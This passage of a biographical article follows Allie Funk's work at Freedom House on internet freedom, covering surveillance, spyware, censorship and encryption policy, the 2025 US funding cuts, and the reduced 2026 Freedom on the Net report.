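In July 2023 the Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Funk and her co-authors thought this was a useful start but wanted binding law. One reason was that several large platforms had just cut the teams that deal with harmful content, most dramatically Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The edition's recommendations include:

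- independent audits of AI systems and assessments of their effect on human rights
- notice when an automated system makes a decision about someone, with a human alternative and a way to appeal
- labels on AI-generated media, and public money for tools that detect it
- a ban in the European Union on AI for facial recognition and predictive policing
- a US federal privacy law that limits how much personal data companies collect and what they use it for

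These proposals would restrain governments as well as companies, which fits Funk's earlier work on platform regulation. They also depend on independent courts and regulators. Without them, governments can use even a sensible rule to censor, as two cases in the 2026 edition show. Funk had left Freedom House by then, and the analysis is Vesteinsson's.

In February 2026, India began requiring platforms to label AI-generated content clearly and, according to DW, permanently. In *Freedom on the Net 2026*, Vesteinsson (2026) calls labeling a positive step. But the same rules cut the time platforms have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. The authorities can order the removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian law, not just AI fakes. Three hours is too short for careful review, so civil society groups expect platforms to delete journalism and satire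 to be safe. The 2023 essay described the same mechanism, but India's new deadline is much shorter.

The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone's image or voice without permission, or to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation. The law has an exception for journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest two online journalists, apparently over their coverage of a gang's video that accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was made with AI. Three years earlier, a politician in Tamil Nadu had also called a recording fake, but he could only hope that people would believe him.

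Vesteinsson supports efforts to make platforms remove AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent, and cites the United Kingdom, which extended its criminal law to cover AI tools in February 2026. Hendrix and Jahangir note that the 2026 edition also urges governments to protect free expression when making decisions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement.

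## What public roles did Funk hold, and how did her time at Freedom House end?

While she ran *Freedom on the Net*, Funk held roles in three outside organizations and wrote regularly for the press. Her last year at Freedom House was 2025, when the US government cut off its grant for the report.

### Advisory and board roles

Funk represented Freedom House on the Advisory Network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that cooperate on internet freedom. The network gives these governments outside advice. The United States belonged to the coalition at the time, so she was advising at least one government that her team graded.

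The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors to protect free expression and privacy. It had recently passed 100 members when it announced a new board in May 2024, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!* (2024). The board sets strategy and oversees operations. Companies are its largest group but do not have a majority. Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* lists twelve places for companies, six for civil society, four for academics and three for investors, alongside an independent chair and vice chair.

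Funk's dates on the board are uncertain. An older biography at Tech Policy Press mentions only that she represented Freedom House at GNI. She was a board member by June 2025, according to her biography in *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote. She may have joined with the 2024 board or served on the one before.

It is also unclear when she left. Freedom House's profile of her describes the Freedom Online Coalition role in the past tense but still lists her on GNI's board. GNI's list, as of March 2026, omits her and includes Vesteinsson as an alternate for civil society. GNI's record of its own board is the better evidence. Most likely her seat had ended by then and Vesteinsson had taken over as Freedom House's representative.

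Funk's profile also describes her as a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank and membership organization. Term membership is for younger professionals and lasts a fixed number of years. Members hold it as individuals, so she would not have lost it by leaving Freedom House.

### Articles on surveillance, censorship and trade

Freedom House's list of her selected publications has 28 entries, dated from January 2019 to November 2024. She wrote all five 2019 articles alone, and every entry after April 2023 has at least one co-author.

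In July 2019 WIRED published Funk's account of refusing a facial recognition scan at an airport. She later described the experience for The Markup's *Can I Opt Out of Facial Scans at the Airport?* (2020). As she waited to board a Delta flight to Tokyo, staff told passengers to put their passports away because they were scanning faces instead. She didn't recall anyone mentioning that passengers could refuse. To opt out, she had to leave the line, ask at Delta's information desk and line up again. Staff at the gate then scanned her passport, which took perhaps a couple of seconds longer than a face scan.

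She told The Markup that she felt a moral obligation to resist surveillance technology, even in small ways. One refusal makes little difference to a system that had already processed more than 42 million travelers, but her experience shows that a right to refuse is hard to use when nobody mentions it and people have a plane to catch. Varoon Mathur, a researcher who studies the social effects of machine learning, had more trouble with a Delta flight to Paris. Staff told him he couldn't board without a scan, and he gave in after about 15 minutes.

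US Customs and Border Protection, which runs the matching system, said it deleted photos of US citizens within 12 hours of a match. It kept temporary foreign visitors' information for 75 years.

Funk next focused on what companies should do when a government orders them to censor. Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, ordered several internet shutdowns and blocked Facebook, which about 22 million people there relied on. Two weeks later, in Just Security's *Myanmar is Experiencing a Digital-Age Coup*, Funk argued that mobile providers and platforms had a duty to resist. She expected little from the state-owned provider, but thought the foreign companies Telenor and Ooredoo, which had about 31 million subscribers between them, were in a better position to refuse.

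Funk wanted the companies to challenge orders through every available legal channel. If they still had to comply, they should keep the restrictions as short and narrow as possible, record every demand and tell the public. She acknowledged that a government can take away the license of a company that resists. The authorities had reportedly threatened to do so in 2020.

Her request for openness was more realistic. Telenor obeyed a blocking order that it considered lawful in Myanmar, but said publicly that the order violated international human rights standards. Its statement told users who was responsible but didn't get them back online. Fixed-line internet had only recently returned, after 72 nights of near-total shutdown, when PEN America, a writers' organization, picked up Funk's phrase "digital-age coup".

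In May 2021 she wrote in the Washington Post about AirTag, Apple's small tracker for finding lost keys and bags. Her argument, summarized in the headline, was that the device "offers convenience but poses serious threats", and that other products do too. Someone can track a person by hiding an AirTag in their coat, so this kind of surveillance doesn't require a government.

Funk wrote about spyware, software that secretly breaks into a phone, with Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. In March 2023, President Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. *Biden's Spyware Order* (Feldstein and Funk, 2023) explains that an agency must first assess whether a product threatens national security or could be used by foreign governments to violate human rights or target Americans. The agency must then check a classified list of prohibited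 vendors and ask the White House for approval. Feldstein and Funk expected few purchases to be approved.

They also pointed out that the order did not cover spyware that governments develop themselves or apply to state and local police departments, which make up the vast majority of US law enforcement agencies. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had already demonstrated its products to police in New York, Los Angeles and San Diego. A later president could also reverse the order, so Feldstein and Funk wanted Congress to write it into law.

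Other countries had to act too, because spyware firms can move to wherever export rules are weakest. At least 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones. Feldstein and Funk wanted democracies to adopt similar export rules, and suggested the Freedom Online Coalition, which then had 37 member governments and was chaired by the US, as one place to agree on them. Human rights groups had documented abuses for years, but Feldstein and Funk thought the hacking of at least 50 US government employees had helped persuade hesitant officials.

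In October 2023, in talks at the World Trade Organization, the United States withdrew its support for rules that let data cross borders and limit governments' power to require local storage. It did so partly to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. In a Tech Policy Press article that November, Funk and Brody called the reversal a threat to the free and open internet. This fits Funk's case against data localization, but it is harder to reconcile with her support for regulating platforms, since critics of the old rules feared that companies would use them against new laws.

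Funk also gave radio, television and podcast interviews, mostly about the annual report.

### The 2025 funding cuts

On January 20, 2025, the Trump administration froze all programs funded by US foreign aid. The freeze ultimately ended more than 80 percent of Freedom House's programs and activities, which had covered more than 140 countries, and Freedom House laid off much of its staff. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) quotes Freedom House's announcement.

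According to Freedom House, the government terminated the State Department's multiyear grant for *Freedom on the Net* on March 4, three months before the coverage period ended. Freedom House found other funding but had to end its long-standing contracts with outside researchers. The 2025 credits list six staff members, down from ten in 2024. They also list 19 outside experts or organizations, plus anonymous experts from four countries, compared with more than 95 outside researchers in 2024.

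The cuts also threatened a network of more than 200 internet freedom defenders that Freedom House supported, as Hendrix and Jahangir note. According to CEPA's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship*, the US government also stopped funding other experts who built anti-censorship and encryption tools, and groups that helped journalists and activists under threat. Republican and Democratic administrations had both supported these programs.

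### Tunnel Vision

In June 2025 Funk and four co-authors published *Tunnel Vision*, about the same kinds of tools. Baker and Vesteinsson were also from Freedom House, and Nils Berglund and Patryk Pawlak were from the European University Institute. The European Union funded the project. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did most of the work.

One of the main tools is the virtual private network, or VPN. It encrypts a person's internet traffic and sends it through another server, often in another country. The local internet provider can see the connection to that server but not which blocked website the person is reading. Governments can block the addresses of known VPN servers or inspect traffic for patterns typical of VPNs. Inspection can be more effective because many VPNs use the same protocol, so one filter can stop several.

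With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys to a message, so even the company that runs the service cannot read it.

Baker and colleagues found that at least 21 of the 72 countries in *Freedom on the Net 2024* had blocked anti-censorship tools in the previous five years, and at least 17 had blocked end-to-end encrypted services. All of these countries were rated Partly Free or Not Free. Venezuela's government, for example, blocked Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the social media platform X during protests over the July 2024 presidential election. Proton's VPN then became the most downloaded app in the country.

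Some democratic governments have ordered companies to decrypt messages or asked for special access to them. Others have proposed client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on a person's device before encrypting them. Baker and colleagues argue that such rules would break encryption's protection even without banning it. Anyone who learns about a deliberate weakness in an encrypted service can use it, including criminals and foreign spies.

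Police rightly complain that encryption also hides serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. Baker and colleagues accept this and suggest narrower methods: seizing suspects' devices, requesting user data under judicial oversight, undercover investigations and better ways for users to report abuse. These work best when police already have a suspect or someone reports the abuse. Otherwise, they are a weaker substitute for scanning, so protecting everyone's messages may mean police miss some crimes. The report would be more convincing if it addressed that risk directly.

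Baker and colleagues also recommend that governments fund anti-censorship and encryption tools through foreign aid, months after the United States stopped doing so. Freedom House has a possible conflict of interest because Proton, which donated to *Freedom on the Net 2025*, would benefit from policies that protect VPNs. The EU's funding of *Tunnel Vision* reduces that concern but doesn't remove it, since three of the five authors worked for Freedom House.

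### Her last edition and departure

Freedom House published *Freedom on the Net 2025* on November 13, 2025. The credits list Funk as research director and as one of six editors. Vesteinsson and Baker signed the main essay, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, without her.

Internet freedom declined in 27 of the 72 countries, and Kenya had the largest fall. Authorities in at least 57 countries, a record, arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online. Iyer and Hendrix also report that, of the 21 questions, global scores fell most consistently over 15 years on the one about online manipulation.

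Funk probably left Freedom House in the last seven weeks of 2025. According to its profile of her, she led the technology and democracy work "until 2025", but the November credits list her with the current staff, separately from six former staff members. Her social media profile also still listed the post that month. By March 2026 Freedom House was calling her its former research director. This estimate assumes the credits were up to date, and no source gives an exact day.

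No source gives a reason for Funk's departure. She was still in her post months after the layoffs that followed the aid freeze earlier that year, which makes the funding cuts a less likely explanation.

Web and news searches found no new job and no articles by her since she left, though she may well have a job they missed. The newest entry on Freedom House's list is a November 2024 article about attacks on fact-checkers, which she wrote with Vesteinsson and Baker for the Council on Foreign Relations.

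### The report after Funk

Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix in November 2025 that Freedom House was still working out how to continue the research each year. The 2026 edition, published on October 22, covers 38 countries, and Freedom House paused coverage of the other 34. Vesteinsson, by then deputy director of research, is the main essay's only credited author.

Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries and improved in eight. Vesteinsson counts this as the 16th consecutive year of global decline. That streak is now harder to interpret because Freedom House chose the 38 countries to represent a range of regions, political systems and types of internet control, and a different selection could have changed the balance of gains and losses. A single country's score is easier to compare with its score the year before.

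Some of the year's events are directly relevant to *Tunnel Vision*. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Iranian government cut most people off from the internet for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown the project has recorded. An ordinary VPN doesn't work without an internet connection. The 2026 edition adds a recommendation to support satellite internet, although Iran jammed Starlink's satellite signals.

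In March 2026 Utah passed a law requiring adult websites to analyze traffic for signs that visitors from the state were using VPNs to avoid age checks. Vesteinsson warns that websites may have to treat encrypted traffic as suspicious, although many people use VPNs for privacy and security.

The latest edition has no new scores or summaries for countries outside the 38, so campaigners there cannot use it against a bill in the way Funk had described. In its note on the pause, Freedom House asks readers for donations but gives no date for resuming coverage of the other 34 countries.
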